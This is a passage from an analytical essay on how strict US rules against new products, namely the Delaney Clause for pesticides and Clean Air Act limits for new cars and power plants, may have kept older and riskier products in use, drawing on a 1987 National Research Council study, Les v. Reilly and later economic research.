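The same reasoning applies when a regulator removes an old product, except that r_new becomes the risk from the banned product and r_old the risk from its replacement. Benomyl, which Du Pont had sold in the United States since 1972, was the most widely used systemic fungicide in the world. It had received several section 409 tolerances before anyone knew that it caused liver tumours in mice. By 1986 the EPA had good data on the tumours it caused and the residues it left, and Du Pont accepted that it was oncogenic and became concentrated in some processed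 foods. The agency could no longer cite missing evidence, as it had for other old products, but it postponed its decision so that it could invite public comment. Benomyl was later one of the pesticides at issue in the 1992 court case *Les v. Reilly*.

Strict enforcement of the clause would have threatened benomyl on apples, grapes, citrus, rice and tomatoes, which accounted for about a third of its sales. To estimate the effect on cancer risk, the committee recalculated the risk on several crops as if growers had stopped using benomyl and treated the same acres with the fungicides they seemed most likely to use instead. It did the same for the EBDCs. The calculations again assumed residues at the legal limit, but counted only treated acres.

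| Fungicide banned | Crop | Assumed replacement | Change in estimated cancer risk from fungicides on the crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benomyl | Apples | Half captan, half mancozeb | +26.4% |
| Benomyl | Peanuts | Chlorothalonil | +14.8% |
| Benomyl | Tomatoes | Half captan, half mancozeb | +3.2% |
| Benomyl | Tomatoes | Chlorothalonil | +1.5% |
| EBDCs | Tomatoes | Half captafol, half chlorothalonil | +46% |
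| EBDCs | Apples | Captan | −18% |
| EBDCs | Apples | 40% captan, 60% folpet | −6.7% |
| EBDCs | Apples | 60% captan, 40% benomyl | −33% |
| EBDCs | Potatoes | Chlorothalonil | −62.1% |

Banning benomyl raised the estimated risk in every case because the replacements were more dangerous. The committee calculated that removing benomyl from apples without replacing it would reduce the risk by only 4.8 percent. The captan and mancozeb that took its place therefore added 31.2 percentage points, or 6.5 times as much as benomyl had contributed. At that ratio, the ban would raise the risk if growers treated more than about 15 percent of the former benomyl acres with the replacements. On peanuts, chlorothalonil was about 14 times as risky as benomyl, so the break-even point was about 7 percent. On tomatoes, the replacements were only two or three times as risky, so growers would have to treat a third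 to a half of the acres before the risk rose.

The 15 percent increase for peanuts was small in absolute terms, because the estimated risk from each fungicide on the crop was below 1 in a million. The committee assumed for this exercise that benomyl residues concentrated in every crop it examined. But the EPA's database listed no processed form of the peanut for these pesticides, so under the agency's existing definitions the Delaney Clause would not have removed benomyl from peanuts.

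On rice, by contrast, a benomyl ban would have reduced the cancer risk from fungicides, but it would have left farmers with no chemical protection against blast and stem rot, which destroyed around 12 to 15 percent of the crop each year. Benomyl was the only pesticide registered against either disease, so farmers had nothing to switch to and s would have been zero.

The committee listed fosetyl-Al and metalaxyl as possible replacements for benomyl on fruit and vegetables, alongside captan, captafol and the EBDCs. Refusing fosetyl-Al for those crops left growers with fewer low-risk alternatives, which made any later EPA ban on benomyl more dangerous.

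### Why the EBDC results were mixed

The EBDCs were the most widely used group of fungicides in the world, and American growers applied them to about a third of all fruit and vegetables. The effect of a ban on total risk depended mainly on what growers used instead. Tomato growers would have switched half of their land to captafol, which was particularly risky on that crop, and total risk would have risen by nearly half. Potato growers would have switched all of their land to chlorothalonil, which was less risky on potatoes than the EBDCs, and total risk would have fallen by 62 percent.

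The equal split on tomatoes was an assumption. The committee quoted blight control costs of $3.80 an acre for captafol, $5.80 for chlorothalonil and $3.00 for EBDCs. If tomato growers had chosen mainly on price, they would have used more captafol, and the risk would have risen by more than 46 percent.

The order of the bans would also have mattered. On apples, the best result in the committee's table came from replacing EBDCs with a mixture of captan and benomyl, which reduced the risk by a third. But the EPA expected to finish its review of benomyl in 1986 and of the EBDCs in 1987. If it had banned each fungicide as soon as the evidence was complete, apple growers would have lost benomyl before they needed it to replace EBDCs. The committee warned that the Delaney Clause could lead to worse substitutions because a ban would depend on when the studies arrived rather than on how dangerous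 the product was.

The National Academies chapter concluded from these results that regulating fungicides one at a time would not significantly reduce risks. This is too sweeping, because the committee's own figures show a large reduction on potatoes from banning a single group of fungicides, and smaller ones on apples. A more accurate conclusion is that the EPA could not know whether a ban would help until it had compared the banned product with its likely replacements on each crop.

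The calculations also cover only the first few years after a ban, before new products could reach the market. The committee found at least nine new apple fungicides in field trials and three or four promising ones for peanuts, most or all of them apparently not oncogenic. None of the apple fungicides matched the existing products against summer diseases, a serious problem in the Southeast. A ban on older fungicides would have given companies a reason to develop better replacements, but the committee thought that losing income from existing products might lead companies to spend less on research overall.

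### Lowering the limits for a whole crop

For fungicides, the committee proposed reducing the legal residue limits for all the oncogenic products on a crop at the same time, which it called cropwide tolerance reduction. The EPA could set the new limits as low as the smallest residue that laboratories could detect. Growers could keep a range of fungicides, but would have to use them in ways that left less on the food.

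Suppose growers treat 50 acres with fungicide A, which carries 10 units of risk per acre, and 50 acres with fungicide B, which carries 4. The total risk is 700 units. If the EPA bans B because its studies happen to arrive first, and growers switch to A, the total rises to 1,000. If the EPA instead cuts the residues of both to a fifth, A carries 2 units per acre and B carries 0.8. The total falls to 140, or to 200 if every grower then chooses A. Banning A alone would reduce the total to 400, which is still higher than if the EPA reduced both residues.

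The committee recommended this approach for fungicides because most were oncogenic and interchangeable, and few alternatives were ready. It was less suitable for corn and soybean herbicides or cotton insecticides, where one or two products caused nearly all the risk and farmers had many substitutes that did not cause tumours. The EPA could ban the worst product with little danger that growers would switch to something as bad.

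Some evidence suggested that growers could reduce residues without giving up a pesticide. The EPA had first refused permethrin on corn and soybeans because its residues concentrated in processed products. The new corn label prohibited spraying once ears had formed, and the soybean label required 60 days between the last spraying and the harvest. Tests then found no detectable residue in the harvested crops, so there was nothing to concentrate, and the EPA granted the tolerances. The committee credited the Delaney Clause with forcing this improvement. A company can sometimes get a refused pesticide approved by changing how farmers use it, so a refusal does not always protect the older product from competition.

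But lowering a limit reduces how much fungicide people eat only if it makes growers change how they spray, and many tolerances were far above actual residues. Cutting the limit for captan on apples from 25 parts per million to 1 would reduce the committee's estimate of the risk by 96 percent. If the food surveys were right, however, residues were already well below 1 part per million, so growers would not have to change anything and people would eat as much captan as before.

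A study confirmed that ethylenethiourea, which forms when EBDC fungicides break down, caused cancer in rats. In 1971, after that study, EPA and FDA staff recommended revoking all EBDC tolerances except where no residue was detectable. The EPA did not revoke any, but in 1972 the manufacturers agreed to lower the limits on major crops. The government had previously raised many of these limits, and even after the cuts they remained between 5 and 15 parts per million.

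Stricter limits would also have affected some regions much more than others. Florida celery growers sprayed EBDCs about 20 times to control blight, while California growers needed about seven applications. The committee did not calculate how far limits would have to fall on each crop, how much this would reduce cancer risk, or how many growers could comply. Its case for crop-wide limits therefore rests on the reasoning about substitution, without estimates of the results like those for the benomyl and EBDC bans.

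## Les v. Reilly and the dispute over what kept old pesticides in use

The committee had advised the EPA to allow very small cancer risks, as long as it held old and new pesticides to the same standard. In October 1988 the EPA announced that it would stop reading the Delaney Clause literally and would overlook risks it considered trivial. Environmental groups, the state of California and others challenged the new policy, and in July 1992 a federal appeals court set it aside. In *Les v. Reilly*, Judge Mary Schroeder (1992) wrote that Congress had meant to ban every cancer-causing additive, however small the risk. The ruling settled what the law required, but lawyers and toxicologists were still arguing several years later about why riskier old pesticides had lasted so long.

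### The policy of excusing trivial risks

Under its 1988 policy, the EPA proposed to approve cancer-causing residues that rose above the raw-crop limit during processing, provided the risk was "de minimis", a legal term for too small to matter. Frank Cross (1997), in *The Consequences of Consensus*, gives the threshold as one extra cancer per million lifetimes. According to Turner, a pesticide whose risk exceeded that level could still have a tolerance on a raw crop if its benefits outweighed its risks, but not if the crop had a processed form that needed its own tolerance.

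Fosetyl-Al on hops would have passed this test easily. But the policy immediately benefited old products. The EPA published the policy with a list of pesticides it had found to cause cancer, and announced that it would not immediately revoke the processed-food tolerances of those whose risk was trivial. It had granted these tolerances before it had evidence of tumours.

In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), the federal appeals court in Washington had already rejected the same idea for colour additives. The FDA had approved two dyes that caused cancer in animals, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, because it estimated the risk to people at only 1 in 19 billion and 1 in 9 million. The court held that the anti-cancer clause for colour additives, which is worded almost identically to the one for food, left no room for an exception, but it did not decide whether the same was true of food additives.

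In May 1989 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC, an environmental group), the state of California, the consumer group Public Citizen, the trade union federation AFL-CIO and several individuals asked the EPA to revoke 14 processed-food tolerances. The agency at first agreed to revoke some of them, including the one for the insecticide phosmet, but changed its mind about phosmet when the company that held the registration objected. In its final order, in February 1991, the EPA refused to revoke the tolerances of four pesticides, and the petitioners challenged the order in court. The day after the court ruled, the Los Angeles Times (1992) reported state figures on how many of California's processed crops each pesticide was used on.

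| Pesticide | Type | Processed foods at issue | Processed crops in California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benomyl | Fungicide | Raisins, tomato products | About 40 |
| Mancozeb | Fungicide | Raisins; bran and flour of barley, oats, rye and wheat | 11 |
| Phosmet | Insecticide | Cottonseed oil | 12 |
| Trifluralin | Herbicide | Peppermint and spearmint oils | About 36 |

### What the court decided

The EPA argued that the Delaney Clause made little sense beside the law on raw food, which let the agency approve cancer-causing pesticides. Schroeder replied that the flow-through rule already reconciled the two, because the clause applied only to residues above the raw-crop limit.

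The agency also argued that Congress never meant to treat pesticides so rigidly. Schroeder accepted that the clause's legislative history does not focus on pesticides. But Delaney had pressed for the ban partly because the FDA had allowed small amounts of Aramite, a cancer-causing pesticide, in food. Scientists had also told Congress that nobody could establish a safe dose of a carcinogen, which was a reason to ban all carcinogens, not just potent ones.

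Finally, the EPA relied on the National Research Council's 1987 study. Schroeder summarised its argument as a warning that strict enforcement could bar some pesticides while sparing more dangerous ones whose residues did not concentrate. This is the committee's example of pesticides X and Y, which were both already on the market. The study also found that the EPA had kept out safer new products, but the court had no need to consider that finding because all four pesticides in the case were established products. Schroeder did not dispute the study's reasoning, but wrote that neither the court nor the EPA could rewrite the statute: "If there is to be a change, it is for Congress to direct."

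The opinion is misleading about how the clause had been enforced. Citing the EPA, Schroeder wrote that it had been "strictly and literally enforced" from 1958 until the decisions under review. That fairly describes how the agency had interpreted the clause and how it had treated new pesticides since 1978, but the agency had left the tolerances for old pesticides in place.

### Four years of slow enforcement

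After the ruling, the EPA could no longer keep an old pesticide's processed-food tolerance on the ground that the risk was tiny. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 1993, and the EPA issued a revised order the same year, according to the agency's account in the Federal Register (1994). In July 1993 the EPA ordered the disputed tolerances revoked for all four pesticides, but manufacturers won delays in several cases. By early 1994 it had listed 34 pesticides that the ruling might affect, with about 100 tolerances between them.

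The settlement of a second lawsuit, *California v. Browner*, which the court approved in February 1995, set deadlines for the EPA. The agency had six months to review 35 pesticides with 53 processed-food tolerances, and 18 months to make final decisions on those that violated the law. It had up to five years to decide on about 83 related tolerances for raw crops and to review studies on some 90 pesticides.

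Farm groups disagreed about how much this would hurt. The president of the American Farm Bureau Federation told a Senate committee that a "Delaney disaster" had begun. Leonard Gianessi, of the National Center for Food and Agricultural Policy, told Congress that potato growers would lose the two fungicides they needed against blight. But in California, a Farm Bureau spokesman had told the Los Angeles Times that growers did not widely use the four pesticides for processed foods and could probably find alternatives, though they were nervous about what the EPA might restrict next.

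None of these forecasts was properly tested, because the EPA had barely used the clause against old pesticides when Congress changed the law in August 1996, nearly four decades after passing the clause. Turner reports that by then only three pesticides had final revocations of any processed-food tolerances: mancozeb on wheat bran, propylene oxide on some dried and candied fruit and on starch, and simazine in drinking water and sugarcane molasses.

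### Blaming the zero standard

Cross thinks the standard itself was at fault. Laboratories fed animals the highest doses the animals could tolerate and found that more and more substances caused tumours, while chemists learned to detect ever smaller traces of those substances. A rule that might have stopped a few serious hazards in 1958 therefore came to cover many trivial ones. Cross also repeats the committee's argument about displacement. Daniel Byrd, a toxicology consultant, also argued in a 1997 article for the Cato Institute's magazine *Regulation* that the clause forced growers to use older products that were more toxic overall. Both articles rely on the 1987 study for this point, so neither adds independent evidence.

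Cross also argues, citing recalculations based on actual diets and residues, that the committee's risk estimates for particular pesticides were between 4,600 and nearly 100,000 times too high. Even at the lower end of that range, the total estimated risk from the 28 pesticides would fall from about 6 in 1,000 to about 2 in a million. If Cross is right, the old pesticides were causing very few cancers, so the clause cannot have caused many by protecting them.

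Cross is more worried about other harms, such as poorer harvests, more expensive fruit and vegetables, and danger to farmworkers. After the government banned DDT, for example, growers turned to organophosphates, which were much more likely to poison the people who handled them. When the EPA cancelled one pesticide under the Delaney Clause, mint yields fell by 13 percent. These harms come from removing products that growers already use, so they are reasons to be careful about enforcing a ban against old pesticides, but they do not show that refusing new ones kept the old ones in use.

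Cross also writes that the law effectively grandfathered any pesticide approved before the clause passed in 1958, but the committee had found no tolerances that qualified.

### Blaming the EPA

The NRDC and its allies wanted the agency to enforce the clause against old products too, and the EPA's record supported their complaint. Equal enforcement would have ended the old products' advantage on crops with processed forms, but it would not have allowed the safer new products. Fosetyl-Al would still have been illegal on hops, and growers might have lost the EBDCs as well. Whether cancer risk then fell would have depended on what growers used instead, as the committee's calculations for benomyl showed.

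Weinstein, Holmstead and colleagues (1998) explain in *The Food Quality Protection Act* that the EPA was reluctant to enforce the Delaney clause rigidly because doing so would have meant revoking tolerances for many valuable pesticides that posed insignificant risks. The authors were three lawyers in private practice and the general counsel of the pesticide manufacturers' association, so they had reason to present the EPA's reluctance as sensible. Still, the 1988 policy fits their account, because the agency reinterpreted the clause when it finally had the evidence to enforce it.

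If they are right, the zero standard and the lack of enforcement were closely connected. The clause made no allowance for small risks, so if the EPA enforced it against an old product, farmers would lose something they relied on, even where the health benefit was negligible. Refusing a new product was easier because no grower yet depended on it. A less absolute rule might have been easier to apply to both old and new products. Missing data also held the agency back, but by 1986 that excuse no longer applied to benomyl.

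Turner goes further and argues that the EPA could have avoided the problem without a change in the law. Under the flow-through rule, the agency only had to raise the raw-crop limit enough to cover the concentrated residue. In the earlier tomato example, raising the raw limit from 2 parts per million to 6 would have covered the paste. For fosetyl-Al, the EPA could have set the limit for green hops at 15 parts per million, the figure Rhône-Poulenc proposed for dried hops, instead of 10. Al Meyerhoff, a lawyer for the NRDC, also saw this possibility but considered it a flaw. He pointed out that the EPA's raw-crop limits were sometimes 100 times higher than actual residues.

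Turner's best example is mancozeb on raisins. In 1994 the EPA agreed that raisins did not need a separate tolerance, because producers now washed them and they contained less mancozeb than the unprocessed grapes. But this decision depended on better measurements, not a higher limit. For a higher limit to work, the EPA would also have had to compare processed food with the legal limit rather than with the unprocessed crop, as food processors asked it to do after the ruling. A higher limit would also have allowed farmers to leave more residue on fresh food. *Les v. Reilly* only partly supports Turner, since Schroeder cited the flow-through rule to show that the clause applied to residues that concentrated beyond the raw-crop limit.

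Turner's argument, even if correct, does not refute the committee's finding about old and new pesticides. That finding concerns how the EPA treated them, not whether the law set conflicting limits for raw and processed food. If the agency could lawfully have approved fosetyl-Al by raising a limit, its refusal was its own choice and Congress deserves less of the blame, but hop growers would still have been left with the same older fungicides.

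### Cheap fungicides and few replacements

Old fungicides might have kept much of their market under any rule. Products registered in the 1940s and 1950s still dominated sales in 1987. In the previous 15 years, companies had introduced only four new fungicides that won more than 5 percent of sales on any food crop. The chapter on innovation in the National Academies Press volume says the older products had the same commercial advantages as the EBDCs, as well as low acute toxicity.

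A lack of research did not cause this, since companies spent nearly twice as much, relative to sales, on developing fungicides as on herbicides or insecticides. But American farmers bought about ten times as much herbicide as fungicide, and fungicide sales were divided among many small crops, so a successful new product earned comparatively little. Fungicides were also harder to make safe because it is difficult to find one that does not damage genetic material.

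Fungi had become resistant to the newer fungicides benomyl and metalaxyl where growers used them heavily, and one way to slow resistance was to mix them with an older product. A grower who adopted a new fungicide might therefore keep buying an old one. This makes s smaller in the formula for the effect of a refusal, because blocking the new product would add fewer acres of the old one.

Herbicide makers faced the same clause but had a much larger market, and in the years just before 1987 they introduced more new products than the makers of all other types of pesticide combined. Two new classes, the sulfonylureas and the imidazolinones, did not cause tumours in tests and worked at lower doses than the herbicides in wide use. So where the rewards were large enough, the clause did not keep safer products off the market. The comparison is not entirely fair to fungicide makers, however, because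 their products were more likely to cause tumours and so to be refused.

The committee acknowledged that no one had studied how rules against carcinogens affected pesticide innovation, so it questioned the research directors of 20 pesticide companies. The directors thought the EPA's existing policies put 24 percent of registered pesticides in jeopardy, including about half of all fungicides, but that these products made up only about 9 percent of total sales. They expected testing costs to rise by 5 to 15 percent. More than half said the clause had delayed new registrations by one or two years, but they regarded other problems, such as groundwater contamination, as more serious.

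The committee warned that the directors might be answering in the hope of lighter regulation, which makes it more telling that they did not put the clause at the top of their list. The directors also said that companies often responded to a likely refusal by changing how farmers would use the product, and might carry on with a new pesticide that was only weakly oncogenic. This is hard to reconcile with the committee's belief, stated elsewhere in the study, that most companies gave up once their tests showed tumours. If many persisted, the clause kept out fewer new products than the committee supposed.

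In a 1982 doctoral thesis that the committee reviewed, U. Hatch estimated that when the time from discovery to registration rose by 10 percent, the number of new products fell by 7 to 9 percent. Companies normally needed nine or ten years to bring a pesticide to market, so if the clause added one or two years to every new product, Hatch's estimate would imply a loss of roughly 7 to 20 percent. This is probably too high, because many new products did not cause tumours and the clause gave no reason to delay them. The industry was not obviously cutting back on development either. Its research spending rose by 14 percent in 1985, although domestic sales fell by 9 percent, and it submitted 25 new compounds for registration, ten more than the year before.

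### Did safer products take over after 1996?

The Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 exempted pesticide residues from the Delaney Clause and held them to one standard in both raw and processed food, "a reasonable certainty that no harm will result". For most carcinogens, this meant a lifetime risk of no more than about one in a million. The Act also required the EPA to reassess every existing tolerance within ten years and to speed up the approval of "reduced-risk" pesticides.

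Removing the zero standard immediately helped some old pesticides. Cross reports that the EPA withdrew a number of the revocations it had made after *Les v. Reilly* and allowed farmers to keep using those products. If the standard had been the main thing protecting old pesticides, its removal should have let weakly oncogenic new products in to compete with them.

The best evidence on the longer term is Faye Viray's 2009 doctoral dissertation, *Changes in Pesticide Use and Dietary Risk in the USA*. It covers pesticide use on fruit, vegetables and nuts, and uses national estimates and records from California, the only state that requires full reporting. Between 1994 and 2006, the use of organophosphate insecticides fell by about 50 percent and the use of carbamate insecticides by about 70 percent. Reduced-risk insecticides and fungicides spread steadily and became central to pest control on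 fruit and vegetables. But the use of older fungicides that the EPA classed as probable human carcinogens, including captan, mancozeb and iprodione, fell by only 10 to 20 percent. For most of them, laboratories found residues on food about as often as before.

Safer products displaced older ones, but least among the carcinogenic fungicides at the centre of the Delaney paradox. The main worry about organophosphates and carbamates was damage to the nervous system, which the Delaney clause had never covered. The EPA had put pressure on all three groups since 1996, so the slower decline of the fungicides suggests that the commercial obstacles described by the committee still mattered. An earlier study by Epstein and Bassein, which Viray cites, found no trend between 1993 and 2000 in California growers' use of high-risk pesticides against fruit and vegetable diseases.

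One exception was stone fruit such as peaches, where growers replaced iprodione with fludioxonil, a reduced-risk fungicide. Viray concluded that the greatest benefit to food safety was a lower risk of cancer. The committee had hoped for replacements like this, but the clause would not have kept fludioxonil out, because it does not cause cancer. And if new pesticides still took nine or ten years to develop, companies must have discovered most of the products in Viray's study while the clause was in force. The success of those products is therefore weak evidence that the clause had been holding innovation back.

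Viray estimated that about half of the reduced-risk pesticides were registered through IR-4, a publicly funded US Department of Agriculture programme that produces the data needed to register pesticides for crops with markets too small to interest manufacturers. The estimate deserves some caution because IR-4 helped to fund the dissertation, but it fits the committee's view that small markets discouraged new fungicides.

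The three explanations cannot be cleanly separated using evidence from after 1996, because the EPA was reviewing old pesticides while it approved new ones. By August 2006 it had reassessed more than 99 percent of the 9,721 existing tolerances and recommended revoking 3,200 of them. Growers may have switched because the new products were better, or because they were losing the old ones. Fosetyl-Al, which the clause had kept off hops, would be a more direct test. But it is not among the six new fungicides whose use Viray tracked, so the dissertation cannot show whether it took any of the EBDCs' market.

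## The Clean Air Act's stricter rules for new cars and power plants

It is unclear from the pesticide record whether old products survived because the standard for new ones was zero or simply because it was stricter. The US Clean Air Act helps to separate these explanations. Amendments that Congress passed in 1970 and 1977 required new cars and power plants to meet tighter pollution limits than existing ones, but a company could still sell the car or build the plant if it paid for the necessary equipment. Economists have also had better data on cars and power plants than on pesticides, so they have been able to estimate how long the old ones stayed in use and how much pollution resulted.

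The main pollutant in the power-plant studies is sulfur dioxide, which harms the lungs and causes acid rain. Most of it comes from burning coal. The 1970 amendments led to federal limits on sulfur dioxide from large new boilers but left existing boilers to the states, which were generally more lenient. In 1977 Congress added New Source Review, a permit programme under which new coal boilers also had to remove up to 90 percent of the pollutant, which in practice meant installing a scrubber, a device that cleans the exhaust gas. *Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022) cites EPA estimates that a scrubber for a 100-megawatt boiler cost $25 million to $150 million to install and $0.8 million to $2 million a year to run. An existing plant needed one only if its owner made a "major modification", and the EPA and the industry argued for decades about what counted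 as one.

### Why owners keep old plants longer

An owner deciding whether to replace a plant compares the cost of running it for another year with the full cost of a new one, including construction. The old plant's construction cost no longer matters, because that money is already spent. Maintenance costs rise as a plant ages, so replacing it eventually becomes cheaper. A pollution rule that applies only to new plants makes replacement more expensive and so delays it.

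Stavins (2005), in *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation*, derives this result from a standard model of investment. The paper is an early version of a review, published in 2006, of rules that differ by the age of the product. In the model, a machine earns net revenue NR each year before maintenance. Maintenance costs C(t) at age t, a new machine costs M, and the interest rate is r. If companies can freely enter the industry, they add machines until a new one only just pays for itself over its life, T:

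∫₀ᵀ [NR − C(t)] e^(−rt) dt = M

The owner retires the machine when maintenance uses up all the revenue:

C(T) = NR

A rule that raises M for new machines discourages companies from building them. Output becomes scarcer, and prices rise until NR is high enough to cover the extra cost. Owners of old machines also earn the higher revenue but don't pay for the new equipment, so they can afford more maintenance, and T increases.

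Requiring scrubbers only on new coal plants can delay the replacement of old ones, which keep polluting in the meantime. Suppose a coal plant costs $50 million a year to run when it is new and $2 million more for each year of age. A replacement costs an average of $110 million a year over its life, including construction. The owner replaces the old plant at age 30, when its running cost reaches $110 million. If every new plant must have a scrubber costing $20 million a year, a replacement costs $130 million a year, and the owner waits until the old plant is 40.

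In a hypothetical group of 30 of these plants, one of each age from 0 to 29, each plant emits 10 units of pollution a year. A new plant would emit 6 units without the rule and 1 with it. Without the rule, owners replace one plant a year, and each replacement cuts annual pollution by 4 units. With the rule, owners replace no plants for ten years, then one a year from year 11, and each replacement cuts annual pollution by 9 units.

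| Year | Annual pollution without the rule | Annual pollution with scrubbers on new plants only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 300 |
| 10 | 260 | 300 |
| 18 | 228 | 228 |
| 30 | 180 | 120 |
| 40 | 180 | 30 |

Annual pollution is higher than it would be without the rule until year 18, and lower afterwards. Total pollution since the rule began stays higher until year 30. Each postponed new plant keeps one old plant running, so s, as used earlier for fosetyl-Al, is 1 until the old plant closes.

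How long the rule raises annual pollution depends on how long it delays replacement and how much new plants would emit without scrubbers. If the rule delayed replacement by one year instead of ten, annual pollution would be lower by year 2. But if new plants would have emitted only 2 units even without scrubbers, the rule would not reduce annual pollution until year 37, because it would be delaying plants that were already nearly as clean as it required.

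The delay would disappear if old plants needed scrubbers too. A scrubber would add $20 million a year to an old plant's running cost, bringing it to $130 million at age 30, when the owner would replace the plant. Pollution would fall to 30 units as soon as every plant had a scrubber.

Under a zero standard, unlike in this example, spending more does not get a new product approved. If the government rejected every new plant that emitted any pollution, and nobody could build one that emitted none, owners would have to keep repairing the old plants, and the later fall in pollution would never happen.

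### Cars

New and used cars compete for the same buyers, so a rule that makes new cars more expensive also raises the price of used ones. An owner scraps a broken car if:

value in working order − scrap value < cost of repair

Suppose a broken car is worth $200 as scrap and would be worth $1,500 if repaired, but the repair costs $1,400. The repair would add only $1,300 to the car's value, so the owner scraps it. If used-car prices rise by 10 percent, the repaired car would be worth $1,650. The repair would now add $1,450, so the owner repairs the car and it stays on the road, where older cars generally pollute more than newer ones.

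The economist Howard Gruenspecht estimated the size of this effect in 1982. As Stavins describes the study, Gruenspecht measured how strongly sales and scrapping respond to prices, then combined the results with a separate estimate of how much the 1981 standards for carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides added to the cost of a new car. He estimated that the standards reduced new car sales by 2 to 5 percent over the first five years. As a result, carbon monoxide emissions were about 1 percent higher over the first four years than they would have been without the standards, and hydrocarbon emissions were up to 2 percent higher. Nitrogen oxide emissions were lower throughout. After six years emissions of all three pollutants were lower than they would have been without the standards, and by 1990 the difference was 4.5 percent for carbon monoxide and 15 percent for hydrocarbons.

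The study appeared in 1982, so most of these figures are model forecasts rather than measurements. They show a small, temporary increase in pollution followed by a larger reduction, much like the example above with a short delay. Cars wear out fairly quickly, which limits the harm. But Stavins notes that the average life of an American car had nearly doubled over the previous 25 years, so the delay may have become more important.

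The closest thing to a zero standard for cars was a 1990 California rule that would have required manufacturers to include some zero-emission cars in their 1998 sales. Gruenspecht estimated in 2001 that manufacturers would have spread the cost over their other cars and that new car sales would have fallen by 2 to 3 percent. The extra pollution from older cars would have more than cancelled the rule's benefit, which was small because the rule would have reduced the average new car's emissions only slightly.

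Gruenspecht also considered paying owners $250 to scrap 15-year-old cars. In his model, this led to less pollution than either the 1981 standards or no standards.

### Did old power plants last longer?

Power companies' incentive to keep old plants is less obvious, because regulators set their prices for most of the twentieth century. *The Economic Effects of Vintage Differentiated Regulations* (Bushnell and Wolfram, 2006) points out that a company would have no reason to delay a new plant if it could immediately pass the full cost on to customers. In practice, prices adjusted slowly and regulators may have allowed too low a return on new investment, so companies still had reasons to keep old plants.

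Stricter rules for new power plants seem to have kept older equipment in use longer. *Differential Environmental Regulation* (Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue, 1993) studied 44 private utilities from 1969 to 1983 and estimated that regulation increased the average age of their equipment by 3.29 years, or about 25 percent.

A 2022 draft by Bialek and her co-authors compared coal boilers that were exempt from New Source Review with boilers that were not, accounting for their characteristics, location and state limits. The published version, *Still Your Grandfather's Boiler* (Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues, 2025), estimates that the exemption made a boiler 2.4 percentage points less likely to close in a given year, a reduction of 60 percent. This implies an annual chance of closure of about 1.6 percent instead of 4 percent. At those rates, about 85 of every 100 exempt boilers would still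 be running after ten years, compared with 66 without the exemption.

Companies also ran their exempt boilers about 1,150 more hours a year, or 13 percent of all the hours in a year. Stavins cites an earlier study by Stanton, which found that utilities cut output at their newest coal plants when demand was low and kept older ones at full capacity, because scrubbers were so expensive to run.

In their 2006 draft, Bushnell and Wolfram found less consistent evidence. They compared closures in counties that met federal air-quality standards with closures in counties that did not, where a new plant needed more expensive equipment. Units in counties that failed the ozone standard were about three times as likely to close as similar units elsewhere, although old plants should have lasted longer there if replacement cost were the main influence. The effect was weaker where much of the rest of the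 state also failed the standard, which would have made a replacement expensive to build anywhere nearby. Bushnell and Wolfram saw this weaker effect as a sign of grandfathering, but other pressures on old plants in polluted counties were evidently stronger.

Evidence from other industries is also mixed. Becker and Henderson, whose study Stavins reviews, found that chemical manufacturers opened fewer new plants and kept running some old ones that would otherwise have been unprofitable. But Levinson found no significant difference in the age of printing and paint manufacturers' equipment between states that exempted old plants and states that did not.

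### Did pollution increase?

Keeping old plants running longer does not necessarily increase pollution. Nelson and his co-authors found that the equipment's greater age had no statistically significant effect on sulfur dioxide emissions, and that emissions would have been about 35 percent higher without regulation. One possible reason for the lack of effect, Stavins suggests, is that coal plants had stopped becoming more fuel-efficient in the 1970s, so the older ones may not have been much dirtier than the plants that would have replaced them. But an earlier study by Maloney and Brady concluded that delayed retirement had harmed air quality.

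Heutel (2010), in *Plant Vintages, Grandfathering, and Environmental Policy*, used data on about 1,800 boilers a year from 1985 to 1995 to model how owners decide when to replace a boiler, what fuel the new one should burn and whether to install a scrubber. Heutel treated the federal standard as a tax on pollution per unit of fuel that only non-exempt boilers paid, then simulated how owners would respond to changes in the tax.

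In Heutel's model, raising the tax by 10 percent led owners to replace fewer boilers, as the theory predicts, but emissions after ten years were about 10 percent lower. Nearly all the new boilers that owners decided not to build were coal boilers, which emit far more sulfur dioxide than oil or gas boilers. Lowering the tax by 10 percent led owners to build more new coal boilers, and emissions were 4 percent higher. Many of the new boilers in the model were no cleaner than what owners would use instead, although the usual argument depends on new products being cleaner.

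Ending the exemption had a much larger effect. In 1985, 87 percent of the boilers were exempt, and applying the standard to all of them cut emissions by about 60 percent within ten years. This figure depends heavily on how Heutel represented the rule. When the tax fell on total emissions instead, owners could pay less by running their boilers for fewer hours, and ending the exemption reduced emissions by only about 5 percent. Heutel prefers the 60 percent estimate because the actual standards limited pollution per unit of fuel. (The manuscript also says that exempt boilers burned only 7 percent of the fuel. That is hard to reconcile with a 60 percent cut and is probably a mistake.)

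Bialek-Gregory and her co-authors estimate the damage from the extra sulfur dioxide at up to $2.5 billion a year. Their 2022 draft estimated up to $65 billion, based on 1998 emissions, so the damage estimate is much less certain than the finding that exempt boilers stayed open longer.

The exemption may also have discouraged owners from improving old plants, because a major modification would end it. In 2000, Detroit Edison wanted to replace failing turbine blades with a more efficient design. An EPA official ruled that this would trigger New Source Review, and the company eventually agreed not to increase the plant's output. The EPA had begun to enforce the rule more strictly in the late 1990s, and in 1999 the government sued seven utility companies and the Tennessee Valley Authority. *Enforcement of vintage differentiated regulations* (Bushnell and Wolfram, 2012) tested whether cases like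 Detroit Edison's were typical. It found that the stricter enforcement led plants that might lose their exemption to invest less, but had no discernible effect on emissions.

These studies disagree partly because they use two different baselines. Compared with no rule, stricter limits on new products probably increased some car emissions slightly for a few years, and neither Nelson's group nor Heutel found that they increased emissions from power plants. But exempting old plants left much more pollution in place than applying the same limits to every plant would have. The Delaney paradox depends on the comparison with no rule, because it implies that refusing a product such as fosetyl-Al was worse for health than approving it. The Clean Air Act evidence supports that claim only weakly, but it gives much stronger support to the committee's recommendation that regulators apply one standard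 to old and new products.

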